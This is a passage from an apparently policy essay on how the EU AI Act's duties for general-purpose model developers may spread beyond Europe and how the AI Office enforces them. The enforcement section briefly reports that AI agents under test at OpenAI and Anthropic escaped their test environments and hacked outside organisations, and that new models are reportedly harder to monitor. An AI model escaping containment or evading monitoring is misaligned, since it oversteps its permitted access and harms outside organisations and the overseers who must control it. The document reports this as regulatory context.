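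The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from those summaries.

### Signing the Code, or complying without it

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have confirmed that following the voluntary Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. For the first year, the AI Office also undertook to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for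 General-Purpose AI Models*.

A company that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In practice, it sends the AI Office a report that explains how it intends to comply and argues that its methods are adequate. It might, for example, explain how its existing safety framework meets each duty in Article 55. A company can also sign in part, as xAI did with the Safety and Security chapter. The choice will change once the EU has formal technical standards for these duties, because a company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply on the points the standard covers.

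### Dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the EU market from that date. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. It also did not rewrite the main duties for those models. The European Commission's *Article 53* marks every passage of the Act that the Omnibus changed, and shows none in that article.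 The legal reference page *Article 55* gives that article's text as unchanged since its adoption.

Two other amendments in the Omnibus do affect the same companies. One gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The other, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that this ban extends to providers of general-purpose generative AI that fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. The ban is separate from the duties in Chapter V.

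### What each duty touches

The table groups the duties by what they mainly affect, because only a change to the model itself directly alters what users outside Europe get. Some duties could fit in more than one group. For instance, a copyright policy governs how a company collects data, but different data also produce a somewhat different model.

| What the duty touches | Duty | Which developers | Where it comes from |
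|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reduce systemic risks, for example through refusals, filters or restricted access | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 55 |
| The model itself | Make copyright-infringing output less likely | Signatories | Code |
| Internal process | Adopt and follow a copyright policy | All | Article 53 |
| Internal process | Appoint a representative in the EU | Those based outside the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies | Article 54 |
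| Internal process | Evaluate the model and assess systemic risks | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 55 |
| Internal process | Keep track of serious incidents | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 55 |
| Internal process | Protect the model and its hardware | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 55 |
| Public document | Publish a training-data summary | All | Article 53 |
| Public document | Publish summaries of the safety framework and model report where necessary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Code |
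| Confidential file | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | All, unless the open-source exemption applies | Article 53 |
| Confidential file | Inform companies that build on the model (publication is optional) | All, unless the open-source exemption applies | Article 53 |
| Confidential file | Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 52 |
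| Confidential file | Report serious incidents | Those with systemic-risk models | Article 55 |
| Confidential file | Give the AI Office the full safety framework and model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Code |

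## Will developers apply the EU's rules worldwide, make a separate EU version, or stay out of Europe?

A developer that intends to obey the AI Act has three options for each duty. It can comply everywhere, comply only in the EU, or keep the model out of Europe, either permanently or for a few months. (It could also ignore the duty and risk a fine, a risk that depends on how well the EU enforces its rules.) The most profitable option differs from duty to duty, and a small calculation helps explain why.

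### Four amounts of money

The calculation needs four amounts:

- F is the cost of meeting the duty once.
- D is the value the company loses by also applying the duty outside the EU, for example because customers there get a less useful model or have to wait longer for it.
- S is the cost of keeping EU and non-EU practice apart, such as building, testing and supporting two versions.
- P is the company's profit from the EU market before it pays for compliance.

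A company that applies the duty worldwide ends up with P − F − D. If it splits, following the duty only in the EU, it ends up with P − F − S. If it stays out of the EU, it gets nothing. The company therefore applies the duty worldwide when D is less than S and F + D is less than P. It splits when S is less than D and F + S is less than P. Otherwise it leaves the EU or waits until the amounts change.

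F, the duty's basic cost, is the same whether a company applies the duty worldwide or makes a separate EU version, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A very expensive duty can drive a company out of Europe, but if the company stays, the basic cost doesn't stop it from applying the duty worldwide. Companies limit a duty to Europe when D is large or S is small. Frankenreiter's account of privacy policies uses the same comparison, without the option of leaving.

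The table works through three duties. All the figures are invented, in millions of euros a year, with P = 2,000.

| Duty | F | D | S | Left if worldwide | Left if split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model for dangerous abilities | 30 | 10 | 120 | 1,960 | 1,850 | Worldwide |
| Send a confidential report to the regulator | 2 | 1 | Near 0 | 1,997 | 1,998 | EU only |
| Limit a capability strictly | 30 | 500 | 120 | 1,470 | 1,850 | Split |

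In the first row, S is high because a company can limit the evaluation to Europe only if it has a separate European model. Testing the one model it sells everywhere is cheaper. By contrast, sending other governments reports like the European one would cost only a million, but not sending them costs nothing, so even a trivial D keeps the practice in Europe.

In the third row, a hypothetical rule makes a model refuse almost every question about finding flaws in software. Security firms in America and Japan would pay well for a model that answers, and the company would lose 500 by refusing their questions. A second version would cost 120, so the company would do better to build one.

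The company stays in Europe in all three cases, because the costs are far below 2,000. Leaving becomes realistic when P is small. If P were 100, the company could still pay for the evaluation, which would cost 40 in total, but it would leave Europe if it faced the capability limit, which would cost 150 even with separate versions.

A single harsh rule could also stop milder ones from spreading. Once the company has paid 120 for a separate European version because of the capability limit, it can cheaply confine other duties to that version. If limiting the evaluation to Europe cost only 5 more, the company would do so, since evaluating the non-European version leaves it 10 worse off.

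A company can split its markets more cheaply by delaying its European launch than by building two versions. Suppose the evaluation takes 20 business days, which the Code of Practice treats as enough for most tests. A company with 2,000 in yearly European profit earns about 8 per business day, so it would lose 160 if its whole European business stopped for that long. The delay would cost less than that because customers would keep paying for the previous model. If it cost a quarter as much, S would be 40 instead of 120. Holding the model back everywhere could cost more than 40 if a rival was about to release something better. In that case, the company would launch in America first and finish the tests before launching in Europe.

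Uncertainty makes waiting even more attractive, because a company can't estimate F if it doesn't know what a duty requires. In a September briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear.

### Documents that anyone can read

Public documents are a special case because a company cannot realistically keep them in Europe, however much it spends. It could block visitors outside Europe from viewing its training-data summary, but one European reader could copy the page and post it elsewhere.

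An American novelist who suspects a company of training on pirated books can read the summary with a lawyer, and competitors can search it for hints about how the company chose its data. These effects are part of D. The company can't avoid them while it sells the model in the EU, only reduce them by disclosing as little as the official template allows.

Duties to publish documents are the most certain to have effects abroad, even if a developer does only what EU law requires. The effect is limited to models offered in Europe. For example, the AI Act does not require a summary of the training data for a model sold only in the United States.

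### Can a developer divide a frontier model?

In the invented figures, splitting is expensive for an evaluation and almost free for a report. For real frontier models, the size of S is in dispute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides.

*The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, an April 2026 article by Christoph, argues that AI companies have less reason to apply EU rules worldwide than companies did under the GDPR. In its account, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. With AI, the trained model can stay the same in every market while the paperwork changes, so a provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else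 the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

The comparison understates how divisible the GDPR was, since many of the American websites in Frankenreiter's study gave Europeans rights they did not give Americans. But Christoph's point about paperwork is sound and applies to much of what the AI Act requires, including technical documentation and reports to the AI Office.

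Iradukunda argued the opposite in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program. According to the article, the Code's safety measures all operate on the model itself, before anyone builds it into a product. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the Code will make its measures their baseline everywhere.

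The two positions are closer than they seem, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. If the EU's requirements eventually force developers to change the model, and the EU specifies them early enough, they could shape practice worldwide. The remaining disagreement is about how many of the Code's measures change the model.

The Code's examples of safety measures differ greatly in how easily a company can confine them to Europe. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists several that a signatory might use, including filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages.

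Filtering happens before or during training, so if a company removes papers on making viruses more contagious, the model will know less about the subject wherever people use it. Restoring that knowledge for American customers would require more training or a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking," in which a company changes a fundamental feature early in development and then has to maintain two sets of technology. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

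Security measures are just as hard to limit to Europe. ALLAI mentions protecting the model's unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. Someone who steals the weights from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use, so protecting only the European copy isn't enough.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a middle case. It comes late in development and costs far less than the original training, so a company could make a stricter and a looser variant from the same base model. The company would then have to test and update both.

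Filters that check users' questions and a model's answers are even easier to vary by country, because they are separate programs. A company can switch them on according to a customer's account, much as Apple allows outside app stores only in some countries. It can also release a model in some countries before others.

Iradukunda is therefore right about some of the most important measures, but the claim is too broad. A signatory has considerable freedom to choose its safeguards. Where a safeguard would annoy customers outside Europe, the company has a reason to pick a filter it can turn off there.

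However, a filter that works only in Europe might not satisfy the AI Office. Developers must reduce the risk of large-scale harm in the EU, and an attacker in Brazil could use an unfiltered Brazilian version against a German hospital. The European Commission already treats a developer's later versions of a model as the same model. A developer could answer that the EU has no authority over a version that nobody offers to Europeans, and the Act doesn't clearly settle the point. If the Commission won that dispute, EU law would require the safeguard worldwide, which would be extraterritorial application rather than a Brussels effect.

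Paperwork can also spread if it saves work elsewhere. In the earlier article from February 2026, Christoph proposed that the AI Office set a common format for evaluation summaries. Each summary would state which version the testers examined, how much access they had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then rely on the summary without ordering new tests. If every government designed its own form, a company might have to prepare a separate package for each.

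A reusable report makes D negative, because using it outside Europe saves money. That saving depends on other governments wanting such reports. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Outside the EU, none of them legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Christoph accepts that countries hoping to build their own AI industries may prefer their own assurance systems, even if these cost more.

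### What is Europe worth to a developer?

The threat of exclusion from Europe matters only if a developer makes a lot of money there. The EU has about 450 million consumers, but published estimates of its share of the frontier AI market are rough.

OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025. A month later it said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide. Dividing the first figure by the second puts the EU's share of users at 15%, but this estimate is crude because the first figure covers monthly use of one feature and the second covers weekly use of the whole service. User share is also an imperfect guide to revenue share, because most people use ChatGPT for free.

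Alphabet, Google's parent company, received about 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that came from advertising, so the figure is better evidence of what Google would risk in a serious dispute with the EU than of what its AI models earn there.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that cites the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. How much of that came from Europe is less clear. If the EU accounted for 10%, European revenue would be about $6.8 billion a year at that rate. If a third of that remained after the cost of serving those customers, P would be around $2.3 billion. The 10% and the third are guesses, but based on them, the P of €2,000 million in the worked cases seems a reasonable order of magnitude for a leading developer.

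P is probably larger than direct European sales suggest. An American bank with staff in Frankfurt may prefer a model that all its offices can use, so a developer that left the EU could lose business in New York too. Anthropic says its new Milan office is its sixth in Europe, which suggests it doesn't plan to leave.

A company can be committed to Europe and still withhold one product from it. In that case, P is only the profit from that product. Most customers, for example, will still buy an iPhone that lacks a new AI feature. A developer that gives away a model's weights earns little or nothing directly from European downloads, so even a modest legal risk can outweigh the benefit of offering the model there. This may be why the licences of free models sometimes explicitly ban European use, while paid services more often arrive late.

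### Late launches and licences that exclude Europeans

Developers have launched products late in Europe several times. The early delays were unrelated to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025.

In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator, which was applying the GDPR, said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July.

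At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Before restoring the service, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. In the same week, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, although it denied that the Italian ban was the reason.

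In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple said the law's requirement that its products work with competitors' could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. European iPhone users got the features in spring 2025, several months after Americans.

OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It extended Sora to the EU and Britain about two months later. OpenAI did not name a particular law as the reason. Britain and Switzerland are outside the AI Act, so the Act can't fully explain why OpenAI initially left out all three.

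Companies have also used licences to keep models out of Europe. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of models with downloadable weights. The licence for the versions that understand images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others built with those models. The text-only versions had no such restriction.

Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold models that understand images because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the company's concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on European users' data. Meta's decision to withhold only these models supports this, since the AI Act has no separate rules for general-purpose models that understand images. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

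The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024. The licence contains no explanation. As with Sora, the AI Act is unlikely to be the only cause, because Britain was excluded too.

Such licences have a clearer legal use now than when Meta and Tencent wrote them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes use in the EU can shift the provider's duties to a company that builds the model into a European product. For a developer with little to gain from Europe, adding this exclusion to the licence may be much cheaper than complying with the rules.

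These cases show that large technology companies will treat Europeans differently when they expect trouble or expense, but none shows a developer withholding a frontier model because of the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. The companies' explanations may also be unreliable. A company that wants weaker rules has an interest in blaming regulation for a delay it might have needed anyway, for instance because it lacked computing capacity.

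### Claude Mythos and the American export order

The most prominent case of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that Anthropic at first seemed to be keeping from Europe. In April, Anthropic announced the model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among them.

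European officials pressed for access through the spring. Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing in May, citing short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the European Commission access to a new model with similar abilities. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU.

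The AI Act was probably not why ENISA had to wait. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic repeatedly justified the limits by citing the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities and the danger of misuse. Most companies in the United States had no access either. OpenAI's offer is further evidence, since the same EU law applied to both developers. However, Anthropic's choice of partners did favour large American firms, with early access going to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) pointed out.

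At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, which would make the agency the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic and ENISA were still negotiating the conditions when the US government intervened.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as applying "whether inside or outside the United States". Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's own employees who were not American citizens. Anthropic said the order's scope forced it to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available.

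The order illustrates non-divisibility, though it came from Washington. It allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens. But a company normally knows a customer's email address and billing country, and neither proves citizenship. An American firm with one account might also have hundreds of foreign employees. S was so high, at least at short notice, that Anthropic accepted losing its American customers for those models.

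The AI Act's scope is easier for companies to apply, because its duties depend on whether a developer offers a model in the EU, and developers already separate customers by country for taxes and payments. If the Act had required Anthropic to suspend the two models in the EU, the company could have blocked European accounts and left the rest alone. The block would have been imperfect, since people can disguise their location, but Apple, Google and OpenAI have all done something similar.

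Even under the American order, the shutdown was only partial. Some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA had no access, according to Constantin. The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to a Euronews headline (2026). Two weeks after the order, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Splitting access was feasible for a short list of approved organisations, even though Anthropic could not quickly do it for the general public.

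ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally got access to Mythos 5 in September. A Commission spokesman confirmed this and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get the newer version 5.1. OpenAI was much quicker, with ENISA getting access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

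The AI Act may have helped at this last stage. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand access to models and compel developers to reduce risks. But the Commission has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the powers took effect, although it may have expected them.

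### How the 2022 predictions have fared

Two studies from 2022 predicted how companies would respond to the AI Act. Both were based on drafts of the law and focused mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring.

In the Brookings analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler predicted a limited Brussels effect. Manufacturers of medical devices or industrial robots would tend to follow the EU's rules everywhere, because varying a production line is expensive. International platforms such as LinkedIn would tend to do the same, because their algorithms learn from one connected network of users. But a firm that builds separate hiring software for each client or region would follow the rules only where it had to.

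Siegmann and Anderljung reached similar conclusions about which products the effect would cover. They thought it particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected some duties, such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, to spread more readily than others.

Nobody can test these forecasts yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. BISI's briefing *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* notes that technical standards were running late and too few organisations could certify products. A manufacturer deciding today whether to redesign a device for the whole world would be acting on rules that don't bind it yet.

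Engler also predicted in the Brookings analysis that most websites would tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since a short notice costs almost nothing. This fits the calculation well, because D is tiny and S is slightly larger. However, such notices are hard to attribute to the EU, since California has required some commercial bots to identify themselves since 2019, and a company might add a label just to avoid misleading its customers.

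Since Engler wrote, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all offered Europeans something different from what they offered Americans, at least for a while. This weakens another of his assumptions, that platforms were reluctant to change how a website works from one region to another. Siegmann and Anderljung were more accurate about one of the laws involved, the Digital Markets Act. They expected much of it to have no strong de facto effect because of the costs of differentiation, and when Apple first opened its phones to outside app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU.

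Siegmann and Anderljung had less evidence about general-purpose models, then called foundation models. They foresaw that the EU might later add duties for these models, and suggested that developers would adapt them even without such duties, so that customers could build products that met the high-risk rules. This might still happen, but the postponement has made it much less urgent. The Act's direct duties on model developers are now the more important route to a Brussels effect. By November 2025, *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) judged that the effect's strength was less apparent in AI than it had been in online shopping and social media.

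Siegmann and Anderljung also considered whether American rules might spread in the same way, but thought this "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU. The export order of June 2026 took two of the world's most capable models away from users in every country within hours, although it was not legislation and did not involve companies choosing a common standard for convenience.

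## Can the EU enforce its rules on American and Chinese developers?

Enforcement of the AI Act is much slower than that of the American export order of June 2026, which took effect within hours. The European Commission gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had questioned dozens of companies without announcing a breach or a fine. If developers come to expect no penalty, they can ignore an expensive duty in Europe, and they would then have no European practice to extend to other countries.

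### From a question to a fine

If the AI Office suspected that a developer had released a model without properly testing whether it could help with cyberattacks, the office would probably begin by talking to the company. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the office calls such "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool. If talking doesn't settle the matter, the office has a series of formal powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out in order.

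Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand documents, such as the test results behind the company's model report. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself if the documents leave questions open, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of systemic risk. The office can appoint panel members to run the tests, and can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission could threaten to use this power even before it took effect. While Anthropic was still keeping Claude Mythos from EU bodies, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the office would get access after August if it needed to, according to IAPP.

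Under Article 93, the Commission might require the developer in the example to run the missing tests and add a filter against hacking requests. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it. The company can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Such a settlement could do more for the Brussels effect than a fine, because a company that promises to bring in outside testers before every release will probably have them test the one model it sells everywhere.

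The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a developer without taking the other steps first. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who points out that a developer risks a fine merely by refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

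Other EU laws allow larger fines, up to 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. But the GDPR relies on national authorities, and critics say some are understaffed and apply the law inconsistently. The Commission fines model developers directly, so a developer gains nothing by putting its European headquarters in the country with the most lenient regulator.

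### What a developer stands to lose

A developer deciding whether to comply will multiply each possible penalty by its probability. For example, a hypothetical company has a worldwide turnover of €60 billion and makes a yearly profit of €2 billion in the EU. Complying with a certain safety duty would cost it €150 million a year.

The largest possible fine is 3% of 60,000, or 1,800. The company expects a first fine to be much smaller, say 600, and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the Commission will catch it and impose one. The expected fine is therefore 60, and the company saves 90 by ignoring the duty.

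The Commission might also take the company's models off the EU market. If the chance of that is 5%, and a year off the market would cost the company 2,000, the expected loss is 100. Together with the fine, this makes disobeying slightly more expensive than obeying.

| What the company does and expects | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Obeys the duty | 150 |
| Ignores it, expecting only a fine | 60 |
| Ignores it, expecting a fine and perhaps a year's exclusion | 160 |
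| Ignores it, expecting a fine and perhaps three years' exclusion | 360 |

Losing access to the EU market can worry a developer more than a fine, even if it is less likely. A fine is capped, but the losses from exclusion keep growing until the company complies. Customers may also sign contracts with competitors and not come back.

However, the threat works only if the company believes it. If the company thought the chance of exclusion was 2% instead of 5%, the expected cost of a fine and a year's exclusion would fall to 100, and it would ignore the duty. The chance is probably low, because exclusion would also hurt European hospitals, banks and software firms that had built products on the models. McNeil (2026) writes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU already sees its deep reliance on American software as a vulnerability. The Commission could more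 plausibly block a single new model that few Europeans depend on yet.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models. It also asked about copyright, according to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests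 for information*.

Not every developer got a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that talks to the office informally may therefore avoid some formal questions.

In May, Christoph argued that if the office began with routine questions to many companies, it would establish regular supervision, whereas waiting for a specific failure would suggest that it only reacts. The August requests look like regular supervision, but the office may also have been reacting to events that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped from their test environments and hacked into outside organisations.

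The Commission questioned the two companies about these incidents in October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In November the Commission pressed for more information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

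On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

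Four months without a fine is not unusual. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still changed the platforms' conduct, because companies that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission was willing to use it.

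The pace may matter less than whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute that such models are covered. The dispute is about the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger if the developer later released the model in Europe.

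The outcome would also affect people outside Europe, because a laboratory in California cannot contain an experimental agent more securely for Europeans than for everyone else. If the Commission wins the argument, some of the companies' riskiest work will fall under a duty that they can hardly apply only in Europe. If it loses, developers will have much more freedom in the months before a release, when they know least about what a new model can do.

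### Thirty-six people

According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. A few days later, McNeil reported that the office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be largely the same people rather than additional staff, because the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

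Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also enforces the Act for chatbots and other systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The office does have outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on the models. A whistleblower's report that a company skipped a test could save the office weeks of work.

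A small staff can send out questions, because the companies do most of the work of answering them, but it is less able to check the answers. Under the Code of Practice, a developer estimates its own training computation, sets its own danger levels and reports its own test results. If a company reports that outside experts failed to get help with a pathogen from its model, the office can confirm this only by examining the tests closely or repeating them. Few people can do that well, and the office has to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

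The dependence on companies became a political issue after the summer's first incident. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and urged the office to use its powers more actively. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports the remark.

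But Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out, and the companies' reporting worked as the Act's drafters intended. His complaint still has some force, because the Commission relied on the companies to tell it, and nothing in this account suggests that the office could have discovered the incidents by itself.

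Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) made more specific demands in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to become able to verify what developers declare, including how much computation they used and how their models performed in evaluations.

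The Commission generally answers such criticism by saying that enforcement has begun. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, and that the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The requests answer the criticism that the Commission is inactive better than the criticism about verification, because a developer responds to a request with another statement of its own. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92.

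### Pressure from Washington

Enforcement against American companies can also be expensive for Europeans outside the AI industry. In July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and President Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response, The Next Web reports. Tariffs might fall on a German carmaker or an Italian wine producer. The Commission could hesitate to act against an AI developer even if it were confident of its case, because retaliation could cost far more than any fine it collected.

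US hostility to EU regulation predates the AI Act's enforcement. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how the US government came to see the EU as a hostile regulator of American companies. Many Americans saw the Digital Services Act in particular as an affront to their constitutional protection of free speech. The US government opposes international regulation of AI because it fears it would harm innovation, and Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax".

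So far there is little sign that this pressure has stopped the AI Office. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more than once after Trump's tariff threat. But information requests take little effort and are easy to defend, so they are a weak test of whether the pressure works. It may have more effect on decisions about new rules. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries did not follow.

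The EU is also trying to persuade other governments directly. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times then reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that Trump's weaker position would make one more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

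The EU also supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The November open letter asks the EU to back a Canadian proposal for a Technology Stability Board. If these efforts succeeded, the rules would spread by agreement rather than through a Brussels effect. But enforcement would be easier, because an American developer could no longer present an EU investigation as foreign interference based on rules its own government rejects.

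### Has the moment passed?

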